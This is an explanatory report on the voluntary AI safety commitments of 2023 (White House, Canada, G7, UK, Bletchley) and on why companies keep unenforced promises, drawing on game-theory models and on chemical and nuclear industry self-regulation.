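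Bengio and colleagues answered that the choice between present and future harms was "not a question of either/or". One of them, Jan Brauner, had already made the argument at greater length that August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), which traced both kinds of harm to the same causes. Developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend, and competition pushes organisations to deploy them too soon, with little accountability if things go wrong. For example, an American health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm measured need by past spending, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan concluded that independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions and more money for safety research would help with both kinds of harm.

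An auditor with access to a company's models could look for racial bias as well as hacking skills. The specific tests that the researchers recommended are narrower. A company could test thoroughly whether its model can design a pathogen without learning anything about whether it rejects women's job applications. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out the harm that models do by performing important tasks badly, although they called this harm important. Brauner and Chan acknowledged that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extreme risks.

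In 2023, Anderljung, Bengio and their colleagues cited the fear of catastrophe to argue for more regulation, which fits poorly with the claim that such fear weakens the case for it. It is harder to say whom their rules would have benefited.

### Did the proposals favour large companies?

Within days, Jeremy Howard of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He had commented on their paper before publication, and he noted that many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

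His argument starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never do harm. A regulator who demands such a guarantee will in practice force companies to keep their models to themselves and sell the public a restricted service. The few people with full access then have far more power than everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. Licences make this worse because newcomers need official permission to compete. Meanwhile, criminals and ambitious states can still steal the weights or train their own models.

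Howard preferred to regulate how people use AI. A hospital that relies on a model to treat patients would face strict rules, but a programmer who trains one would not. If AI made it easier to produce a pathogen, he would secure the machines that print DNA rather than restrict computers.

Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated much of this, listing concentration of power and "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its regulator, among the dangers of their own proposal. To counter these dangers, they suggested subsidies for smaller developers, powers to stop dominant firms abusing their position, and a waiting period before officials could take jobs in the industry. They also supported screening DNA orders, but as an addition to rules on AI development, since some dangers arise before a company has sold anything.

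Much of the disagreement depends on what it costs to build a frontier model. Howard estimated the cost at around $100 million, which thousands of companies and most governments could afford, and he thought volunteers might one day train large models together on their gaming computers. Anderljung and colleagues assumed that training would stay expensive enough for a regulator to keep track of the few who could do it. They conceded that if millions of people could build such models, it might be better to regulate how the models are used and to defend against the dangerous ones.

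## What did governments ask AI companies to do in 2023?

In 2023, governments asked AI companies to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft, label AI-generated pictures and sound, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. Researchers were recommending similar measures, but officials made the requests voluntary and left out the toughest proposals, such as licences and legal liability for harm.

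### The eight White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments on 21 July. President Biden said the seven had a "fundamental obligation" to make sure their products were safe, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The text that the White House published asks for the following:

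1. Red-teaming. For each major release of a new model, the company's own staff and outside experts look at whether it could help someone make a biological, chemical or radiological weapon, whether it could help a hacker, what it can do when connected to other systems, whether it can copy itself, and whether it discriminates.
2. Sharing information. The company sets up or joins a forum where developers agree on common standards and can warn each other about risks, such as a new trick for getting round a model's safeguards. It decides for itself how much to tell the others.
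3. Protecting weights. The company treats the weights of an unreleased model as core intellectual property. It stores them securely, gives access only to people who need it for their jobs, and runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff.
4. Rewarding outsiders who find faults. The company offers bounties, contests or prizes to people who report weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour. If it already pays hackers for reporting flaws in its other software, it can simply add its AI systems to that scheme.
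5. Labelling. The company develops a watermark (a signal hidden in a picture or recording), a record of where the file came from, or both. It also develops a tool for checking whether its own system made a particular file. Text is exempt, so a student's chatbot-written essay needs no label. The duty covers only systems introduced after the watermark is ready, and there is no deadline for developing one.
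6. Public reports. For each significant new model, the company publishes its safety tests, the model's main limitations and its effects on fairness and bias. It may hold back findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.
7. Research on harm to society. The company gives priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy, and commits "generally" to several broader aims, one of which is protecting children.
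8. Useful applications. The company supports work on problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer, and helps students and workers to benefit from AI. This has more to do with the benefits of AI than with its safety.

### Which models the commitments cover

In July, the companies limited five of the eight commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The five commitments cover red-teaming, protecting model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, content labelling and public reports.

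If Inflection had launched a chatbot that August that was far better than its previous one but slightly weaker than GPT-4, the company could have skipped the red-teaming and the public report without breaking its commitments.

Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has a different scope clause, which covers any model more powerful overall than the signing company's own best. If Cohere built a new best model, the company would have to red-team it even if GPT-4 was still far ahead. Under the July clause, a company that never reached the frontier would have had to do very little.

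The two clauses mean the same thing for the company with the industry's best model, but the July clause is much more lenient for a company just behind it.

Both clauses are also vague. Neither text explains how to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another. A specialised model could be the best in the world at designing viruses and still be out of scope because it is worse than GPT-4 at nearly everything else. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each new release. The list of named models suggests July 2023, in which case the commitments would by now cover many models well behind the frontier.

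The September text is looser in other ways. Companies need to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for Adobe, which has little reason to test an image generator for hacking skills, but each company decides what is relevant. In its announcement, the White House said the companies would have "their AI systems" tested before release, and did not mention the scope clause.

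Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies, according to FedScoop. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) does not specify which scope clause Apple accepted. By then, President Biden had signed an executive order that built on the commitments.

### Canada's code

Canada published its code two weeks after the second White House round. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, had first consulted the public for about six weeks and heard from 92 respondents. The code covers general-purpose systems that generate text, pictures or other content. The department's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples. All four were already on the market, so Canada was asking for precautions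 with existing products, which the White House scope clauses largely excluded.

The OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2026) counts 18 measures in the code. The code assigns them to the developers of a system and to its "managers", who put it into operation and control access to it. The developer of a system for public use takes on 16 measures, and the manager takes on six.

Suppose a phone company offers its customers a general-purpose chatbot that another firm developed. As manager, the phone company makes clear that customers are talking to an AI and watches for harm. If it finds that the chatbot is giving inaccurate health advice, it tells the developer, which records the incident in a database and updates the system.

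Canada went further than the White House in two ways. It asked developers of publicly available systems to describe the types of data they had used for training, and to commission third-party audits before release. However, the code has no rules on who counts as an auditor or what they should examine, so a developer could meet the request by hiring a sympathetic consultant to do a cursory review.

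Canada's code had 14 signatories in October 2023, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023). By mid-2026 it had 46, including a large bank, Mastercard and Quebec's regulator of property brokers. OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta, which made the four products the department gives as examples, are not on its list of signatories (2023). Neither are Microsoft and Anthropic. Cohere, IBM and Salesforce signed both the Canadian code and the White House commitments.

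The code originally asked firms to apply the measures "in advance of binding regulation" under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill died when the parliamentary session ended ahead of the 2025 election, as the law firm MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains. The code no longer includes the words about binding regulation.

### The G7 code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published on 30 October, has 11 actions. Eight of them correspond roughly one for one to the White House commitments, and some of the wording is almost identical. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI, which had signed the White House commitments in July, said that the code built on them and would extend them beyond the United States.

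The other three actions are new:

- Developers write, publish and follow policies for managing risk.
- They help to develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate.
- They manage the quality of their training data and protect personal data and intellectual property, including copyrighted material.

The G7 also broadened some of the actions it adopted from the White House. For example, it asked developers to watch for misuse after release, and to test for threats to democratic values and for chain reactions that could affect "an entire city". Unlike the White House, the G7 addressed universities and public bodies as well as companies.

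Many of the actions are qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate" or "where technically feasible". Under one much stricter passage, organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", which the G7 described as "not acceptable". This comes close to a ban, but the code does not define "substantial" or appoint anyone to decide, so each developer judges its own system.

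The G7 had no means of monitoring the code in 2023, but its members promised to develop proposals for one, which later led to a reporting scheme. G7 digital ministers endorsed a wider package that included the code on 1 December, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

### Britain's menu for frontier developers

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* came out three days before the G7 code and is by far the most detailed of these texts. The UK government described nine processes and noted that many leading companies had committed in July to six of them. Two of the other three are watching for misuse of a released model and checking training data for material that could make a model more dangerous.

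The remaining one, "responsible capability scaling", resembles the "if-then" commitments that Bengio and colleagues had proposed three days earlier. A company decides in advance how much extra risk of cyberattacks, for instance, it would refuse to accept, and which safeguards it would need at each threshold. The UK government's suggestions included the following:

- The company defines each threshold precisely enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has crossed it.
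- It sets a second, lower threshold as an early warning.
- If a model reaches a threshold, the company tells the government, puts the safeguards in place and assesses the risk that remains.
- If the safeguards aren't ready, it pauses training or restricts access to the model. It will have warned customers in advance that this could happen.

The UK government was also more specific than the others about outside testers. It suggested that companies give them enough time, let them train the model further, and give them access to a version without safeguards, since someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards. It also suggested letting testers discuss their results, within limits.

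But all of this was optional. The government called the paper a "potential menu" and wrote that companies were "best placed" to decide which processes applied to them. According to a UK government page, it asked several leading companies to describe their policies in all nine areas, but a company could describe a policy that set no thresholds. The government also acknowledged that testing was too immature to detect every risk reliably, so even a company that adopted every process would have to rely partly on judgement.

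### The Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration is mainly about what governments would do themselves. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, adopted it with the European Union. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

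*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that their developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. But the countries only "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing the dangers, so a company that published nothing would be ignoring their request but not breaking a promise.

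### Security guidelines and the NIST framework

The last text of the year, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, is about computer security. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published it on 26 November, with the backing of 21 other agencies. According to Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), the guidelines are for providers of any system that uses AI, so a small firm that adds a chatbot to its website might find them useful, whereas the British menu would be irrelevant to it.

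The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems, and include advice on training staff to recognise threats, checking suppliers and protecting the model. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) described them as a "curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-standing security advice. That description is fair, but the advice still matters because a thief can steal model weights with a stolen password. CISA (2023) presented the guidelines as a complement to the White House commitments. A company that has promised to protect its weights can use the guidelines to work out how.

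Several of these texts also draw on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, had released in January. The White House commitments mention it as an example of the shared standards that companies could develop and adopt through their forum, but signatories did not promise to follow it. In 2024, the White House described the framework as widely adopted, and NIST published guidance on generative AI that builds on it. The Canadian government's later guide for managers of AI systems also refers readers to NIST's standards.

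### The texts compared

| Text | Addressee | Main duties | Reporting | Verification | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Organisations that build or use AI | Manage risks | None required | None required | None |
| White House commitments | 16 signatories | Red-team new models, protect weights, label pictures and sound | Public report on each significant new model in scope | Outside experts take part in red-teaming; no check on the other commitments | None stated |
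| Canada's code | Developers and managers of general-purpose generative AI | Assess risks, test for bias, monitor use, record incidents | Abilities, limits and types of training data, for public systems | Third-party audit before release, for public systems | None stated |
| UK's *Emerging processes* | A very small number of frontier developers | None; nine processes to choose from | Suggested: to government before and during training, and at release | Suggested: independent testers with extensive access | None, because nothing is compulsory |
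| G7 code | Organisations that develop the most advanced AI | Test for risks, monitor misuse, secure systems, protect personal data | Public report on each significant new release | Independent testing; monitoring of the code left for later | None stated |
| Bletchley Declaration | Governments | Cooperate on research and develop national policies | Encouragement to companies to be open about their safety plans | None | None stated |
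| CISA and NCSC guidelines | Providers of any system that uses AI | Build, deploy and run systems securely | None required | None required | None |

### How to tell whether a company kept its promise

Some of the promises are much easier to check than others. In the third White House commitment, for instance, companies promise to limit access to unreleased weights to "those whose job function requires it". An auditor inside the company could check this in four steps:

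1. Get a list of every account that can open or copy the files containing the weights.
2. Compare the list with the account holders' job descriptions.
3. Read the logs to see who has used the files, and why.
4. Try to open the files from an account that should not have access.

Suppose 90 accounts have access to a model's weights, and eight of them belong to sales staff or to people who have left the company. The company has broken its promise to limit access to people who need it for their work. It is harder to judge the case of an engineer who studies why a chatbot is rude, who may need the weights or may be able to do the job by sending the chatbot messages. If the auditor and the company disagreed about such a case, they would still be discussing the same list of accounts.

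People outside the company cannot see that list, and a system card's statement that access is restricted is only the company's own claim. Whether weights have been stolen doesn't show if the company kept its promise either, because a thief can defeat good precautions and a careless company may avoid theft by luck. The promise covers only unreleased weights, so a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download has not broken it.

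The seventh commitment includes "protecting children" in a list of things that companies commit to "generally". It doesn't specify which children, products or dangers. A company could claim to have kept the promise by pointing to a filter that blocks sexual content, a donation to a children's charity, or a single research paper on teenagers and chatbots. A parent whose 13-year-old had received dangerous dieting advice from the company's chatbot would say that the company had broken it. No document could settle the argument, because the parent and the company disagree about what was promised.

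A more precise promise would fix this. For instance, the company could promise that before each release, independent testers would pose as 13-year-olds and ask for advice on extreme dieting in 500 different ways. The company would then publish the number of dangerous answers and delay the release if there were more than five. An outsider could check every part of that promise. But it would cover only one danger to children, and a company might neglect the others to do well on the test.

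The promise about weights is more precise than the seventh commitment, but the scope clause limits it to new and more powerful models. The seventh commitment mentions no particular models, so it applies to all of the companies' products.

### What the texts share and what they leave out

In 2023, the White House, Canada, the G7 and the UK all asked AI companies to red-team their models, publish information about the models' abilities and limits, protect against hackers, and provide ways to identify AI-generated content. They also asked companies to share what they learned about risks. A company with a decent safety team could use the same tests and reports to meet most of these requests.

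None of these governments set a numerical limit on risk. They didn't specify, for example, how much a model may increase an amateur's chances of making a nerve agent before it becomes too dangerous to release. The UK government suggested that companies set their own thresholds. One reason for the lack of numerical limits is that nobody knew how to measure such risks reliably. But without them, an AI company couldn't prove that it had kept a risk "proportionate".

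The texts also didn't give anyone outside a company the power to stop a release. If outside experts tested a new model and found that it gives amateurs real help with a nerve agent, the company could publish a summary of the finding and release the model anyway. It would arguably have kept all eight White House commitments, which require it to test and report but not to act on the results. The release would contradict the introduction to the July text, where the White House wrote that companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe", but that duty isn't among the numbered commitments.

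The other texts would make the release harder to defend. Canada's code includes "proportionate measures" against malicious use, and the G7 would probably regard such a model as unacceptable. A company that had adopted the British thresholds would have prepared for a pause. But the company that wants to sell the model would still decide whether its safeguards were proportionate, whether the risk was substantial and whether to pause.

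## Why would a company keep a promise nobody enforces?

A company may keep an unenforced promise because it could lose customers, staff or insurance cover by breaking it, or provoke a law it would dislike more than the promise. It may break the promise because safety work takes money and time, and a rival that skips the work can release its product first. The outcome depends largely on how likely outsiders are to notice a breach, and on how much the company loses when they do. American chemical companies and nuclear operators have both tried to police themselves, with very different results.

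### Reasons to keep a promise and reasons to break it

A good reputation is worth money, but only if outsiders can tell a careful company from a careless one. In a working paper on corporate self-reporting, Johnston pointed out that all companies have the same incentive to conceal bad news and exaggerate good news. A customer who reads ten glowing safety reports thus learns little about which companies did the tests. Independent certifiers could help, but then someone has to check that the certifiers are honest.

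Large customers can find out more than ordinary ones about whether a company keeps its promises. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that were certified under international management standards. The firms chose how far to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected, so the certificate alone did not show how much work a firm had done. A large buyer of AI could put the same pressure on a supplier, but someone who uses a free app could not.

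Employees can put pressure on a company too. Skilled AI researchers can usually find another job, and some may have chosen their employer partly for its safety promises. If the company quietly drops its tests, they may resign or talk to a journalist. An insurer, a research funder or a scientific journal can also make compliance a condition of its support, according to *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website.

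Fear of regulation is another motive. The same article gives the example of video game publishers, who created a rating system to keep the government out of their industry. This motive fades if legislators lose interest, and until then a company may only need to appear to comply.

Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the public blamed the whole industry. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations imposed them only in industries that citizens and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

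A shared reputation gives every company a reason to want a code, but a weaker reason to follow it. Lenox (2004) explained in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry rather than on individual firms. Suppose ten equal-sized companies share a reputation, and one of them saves $20 million by skipping its safety tests. If the resulting scandal costs the industry $100 million, the careless company bears $10 million of that and is still $10 million better off.

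### Two companies and one promise

Competition can lead two companies to break a promise that both would like to keep. In this invented example, two AI companies, A and B, have each promised to spend three months testing every new model before release. The table gives each company's profit from one release, in points.

| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 5, B gets 11 |
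| A skips the tests | A gets 11, B gets 5 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If both companies test, they earn 8 each. If both skip testing, they earn only 6 each, perhaps because faulty products put customers off AI altogether. If only one skips it, that company earns 11, because it launches three months early and takes customers from its rival.

Company A doesn't know whether B will test, so it considers both possibilities. If B tests, A earns 8 by testing or 11 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 5 by testing or 6 by skipping. A does better by skipping either way, and B can reason the same way. Both skip and earn 6, although each would have earned 8 if both had kept their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

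Now suppose a company caught skipping must pay a fine. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. Skipping alone gains a company 3 points, so an expected penalty of 3 cancels the gain, and a higher one makes testing the better choice. If an inspector catches one breach in five, the fine must be at least 15 points to cancel the gain, because 20% of 15 is 3. If the inspector catches half of all breaches, a fine of 6 points is enough.

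A smaller penalty may get only one of the companies to test. With an expected penalty of 2, a company that skips testing while its rival tests earns 9, more than the 8 it would earn if both tested. But if its rival skips, it earns 5 by testing and 4 by skipping.

A lost contract or the resignation of a research team would have the same effect on the calculation as a government fine if it lost the company 15 points and followed one breach in five.

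### Promises over many releases

AI companies release one model after another, so a company that breaks its promise today may suffer for it later. Suppose A and B both test their models until one catches the other skipping the tests. After that, both skip the tests for good, and each earns 6 points per release instead of 8.

The strength of this threat depends on how much the companies care about the future. Let *d* be the value today of one point earned at the next release. If *d* is 0.9, a point earned two releases from now is worth 0.81 points today. Let *q* be the probability that the rival notices a breach.

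1. A company that skips once gains 3 points immediately.
2. If its rival notices, it loses 2 points at every later release. Those losses are worth 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ and so on, which adds up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*).
3. The rival notices only with probability *q*, so the expected loss is *q* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*).
4. The company keeps its promise if the expected loss is at least 3. Rearranging this gives *d* ≥ 3/(3 + 2*q*).

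| Breaches that the rival notices | Lowest value of *d* at which promises hold |
|---|---|
| All | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.75 |
| One in five | 0.88 |
| One in twenty | 0.97 |

Companies can therefore keep each other honest without any fine if they are patient and breaches are easy to see. If breaches are hard to see, the companies have to be extremely patient. *d* also falls if a company might not survive until the next release. A start-up that has, by its own estimate, a 15% chance of going bankrupt before then cannot have a *d* above 0.85. Its rival would have to notice more than a quarter of breaches to keep it honest.

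The example has only two companies, and with ten it would be harder to punish one cheat without hurting everyone else. It also assumes that nobody makes a false accusation, because a single one would end cooperation for good. Finally, it gives every release the same value, but a company may believe that one model will decide who dominates the market. If skipping the tests for that model brought in 40 points instead of 11, *d* would have to be at least 0.94 even if the rival noticed every breach.

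The most serious omission is harm to the public. The points count only company profits, and the punishment for a breach is that both companies stop testing, which does nothing to protect their customers. If both companies earned 9 points when they both skipped testing, neither would prefer that they both test. Even very patient companies would then have no reason to keep the promise, however many people the untested models harmed.

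### Models of an AI race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues analysed a more elaborate version of the problem. Two teams race through a series of development steps to win a large prize, such as dominance of a market. Each team can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them. If a team that skipped them wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained.

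In the paper's main calculations, an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, the race lasts 100 steps on average, and the prize is worth 10,000 points. With a 60% risk of disaster, two safe teams can each expect about 51 points per step, and two unsafe teams about 31. An unsafe team racing a safe one can expect 61, while its rival can expect less than 1. These payoffs follow the same pattern as the 11, 8, 6 and 5 of the simpler example, so each team is tempted to be unsafe even though both would do better if both were safe.

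The conflict exists only for a certain range of risks. At the same speeds, the formulas give approximately these boundaries:

- Below a 33% risk of disaster, the teams earn more on average if both ignore the precautions.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would earn more if both were safe, but competition pushes them towards being unsafe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone.
- Above 78%, the risk is high enough for teams to be careful of their own accord.

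Han and colleagues then let the two teams promise, before the race, to follow the precautions. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. A team that refuses may ignore the precautions without penalty. If a team promises and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. The researchers calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing best.

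In much of the dilemma zone, the most successful teams made the promise, kept it when racing others who had made it, and punished any that broke it. They ignored the precautions when racing a team that had refused to promise. This result depended on how much punishing a cheat slowed the punisher. When it slowed both teams equally, some teams made the promise and broke it.

When the risk was low, the teams that openly refused to promise did best. Han and colleagues considered this a good outcome, because a rule that punished every unsafe team would have held back useful innovation. But in their model a disaster harms only the team responsible for it. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would have had no part in the race. The two teams' good average results would not make a 30% risk acceptable to those victims.

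The paper's title may also suggest more support for the 2023 codes than the results provide. Teams in the model can refuse the promise, but those that accept it face a penalty if they cheat, and Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to ensure compliance. The White House commitments had no stated penalty. The researchers also contrasted AI with vaccines, whose developers must show evidence of safety before they can profit, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually release its product straight away.

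### Chemical companies: a code without sanctions

King and Lenox tested such theories by studying Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies started in 1989. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to take part. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but could do so by using less paper in its offices.

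Every year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The approach was lenient partly because competition law often limits the penalties that rivals can agree to impose on one another.

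King and Lenox could check the reports because the law had required American factories since 1987 to tell the Environmental Protection Agency how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The researchers used ten years of this data, from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and compared each facility's releases with that estimate.

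The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They were larger and better known than other chemical firms. They were also dirtier than others in the same line of business, which fits the suspicion that some firms join a code for protection. King and Lenox called this a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell careful firms from careless ones when both belong to the same programme.

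Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. But the difference was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between firms. That analysis was a weak test because it relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox found no sign that the programme had made its members better, though they were cautious about claiming that it had made them worse.

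Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their pollution more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. They may also have improved in ways the data did not cover, such as preventing accidents at work. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After the programme began, non-members improved faster than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped indirectly, by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it.

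The industry later changed the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports an industry representative's reply that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party checks. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later praised Responsible Care for its "mandatory compliance and auditing features". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a federal report that credited his research with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme. He added that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that they rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

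### Factories under a regulator's eye

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. In the two-company example, this surveillance makes both companies more likely to be caught if they break their promises, so each has less reason to worry that the other is cheating undetected.

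Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Governments that try to extract promises by threatening a law may get more signatures, but from companies that have less intention of doing the work.

Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on an organisation's willingness to behave well but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

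### Nuclear operators: peer inspection beside a regulator

The American nuclear industry offers the most encouraging example of self-regulation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. Claims Journal (2010) quotes an executive as saying "we sink or swim together". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the industry's support for INPO to its recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the rest.

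An INPO inspection can have consequences at several levels:

1. A team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits the plant and gives it a numerical grade.
2. The company's chief executive receives the findings in person, and other chief executives ask what he or she is doing about them.
3. If the company does not respond, INPO can take the matter to its board. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, mention changes of leadership as a possible result.
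4. The grade affects what the company pays for insurance.
5. In the worst cases, INPO can press the company to shut the plant down. It did so several times in its first 15 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, and also persuaded companies to delay opening plants until they had fixed particular safety problems.

According to the CSIS slides, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, after which a review by senior executives gave it more authority. INPO's reports are confidential, which James Ellis, a former head of the organization, listed among the reasons for its success. Operators may be more open with inspectors who won't publish what they hear, but the public has to trust results it cannot check.

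INPO also has a powerful regulator behind it. King and Lenox reported that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. They called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase borrowed from Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely. An operator that ignores its peers knows that the NRC can close its plant.

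Insurance adds to the motive. The blogger Devanney, who admires INPO and has a low opinion of the NRC, argues that American liability law in effect made nuclear operators insure one another, so one careless operator could directly cost all the others money. He also claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would leave operators little real choice about joining.

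Rees credited INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. That is weaker evidence than King and Lenox had for chemicals, because INPO inspected every American plant, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also regulated the same plants throughout, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Some critics thought the NRC relied on the industry too much. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, later objected to a proposal to replace some of the NRC's engineering inspections with operators' own assessments. He warned that workers' biases can influence which parts of a plant they examine.

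The argument returned in 2026, when E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reported that the NRC planned to inspect power plants less often. Ho Nieh of the NRC justified the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and said the agency had in a sense delegated some of its authority to INPO. But that culture developed while the NRC was inspecting, and nobody can be sure it will survive with less supervision. New companies are also entering the industry, and some may not join INPO.

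### How many AI codes have any means of enforcement?

Most AI codes written before 2020 had nothing comparable. Carlos Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University collected 634 AI "soft law" programmes published between 2001 and 2019. The term covers voluntary codes and looser texts, such as lists of principles and recommendations. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they reported that about 30% of these, roughly 190, publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

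Even this figure makes the codes look stronger than they are, because it includes a wide range of mechanisms. Training staff, setting up an internal committee and paying an independent auditor all counted. Of these, only the independent audit would make outsiders much more likely to discover a breach.

However, many of the programmes contained no commitments that anyone could break. A think tank's recommendations to a government, for example, have little need for a system of fines. *Soft law 2.0*, which describes the same database, classifies 54% of the programmes as recommendations or strategies and another 25% as principles. Only 16 of the 634 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes.

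The project's researchers still regarded the lack of mechanisms as a weakness. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, they argued that soft law works better if people see it as legitimate and it has credible indirect enforcement, such as a funder that insists on compliance. The count stops in 2019, so it excludes the codes of 2023.

### What carries over to AI

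Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few leading companies, so their chief executives could easily meet in one room. The companies also share a reputation to some extent. If one company's model helped criminals shut down a hospital network, legislators would probably regulate all the companies.

Competition is a major difference between the nuclear and AI industries. King and Lenox noted that regulation had reduced economic competition between nuclear operators. A utility in Ohio that shares a safety improvement with one in Texas is unlikely to lose customers as a result. AI companies compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and often release models within weeks of each other. A company that delays a model for three months of tests could lose a lot of business to a rival that does not.

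AI companies may also be less patient. A nuclear plant operates for decades, so its owner has a long future to protect. An AI developer might expect that whichever company first reaches some level of capability will win most of the market. If it does, it has less reason to care about cooperation afterwards, so its *d* in the earlier calculation is low.

Breaches are also harder to see. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law made both report their emissions in pounds of named chemicals. AI has no equivalent unit of danger, and two companies can test their models for hacking skills in ways that can't be compared. Without common measurements, a researcher could not repeat the chemical study on AI developers, and a customer could not easily tell which company had kept its word.

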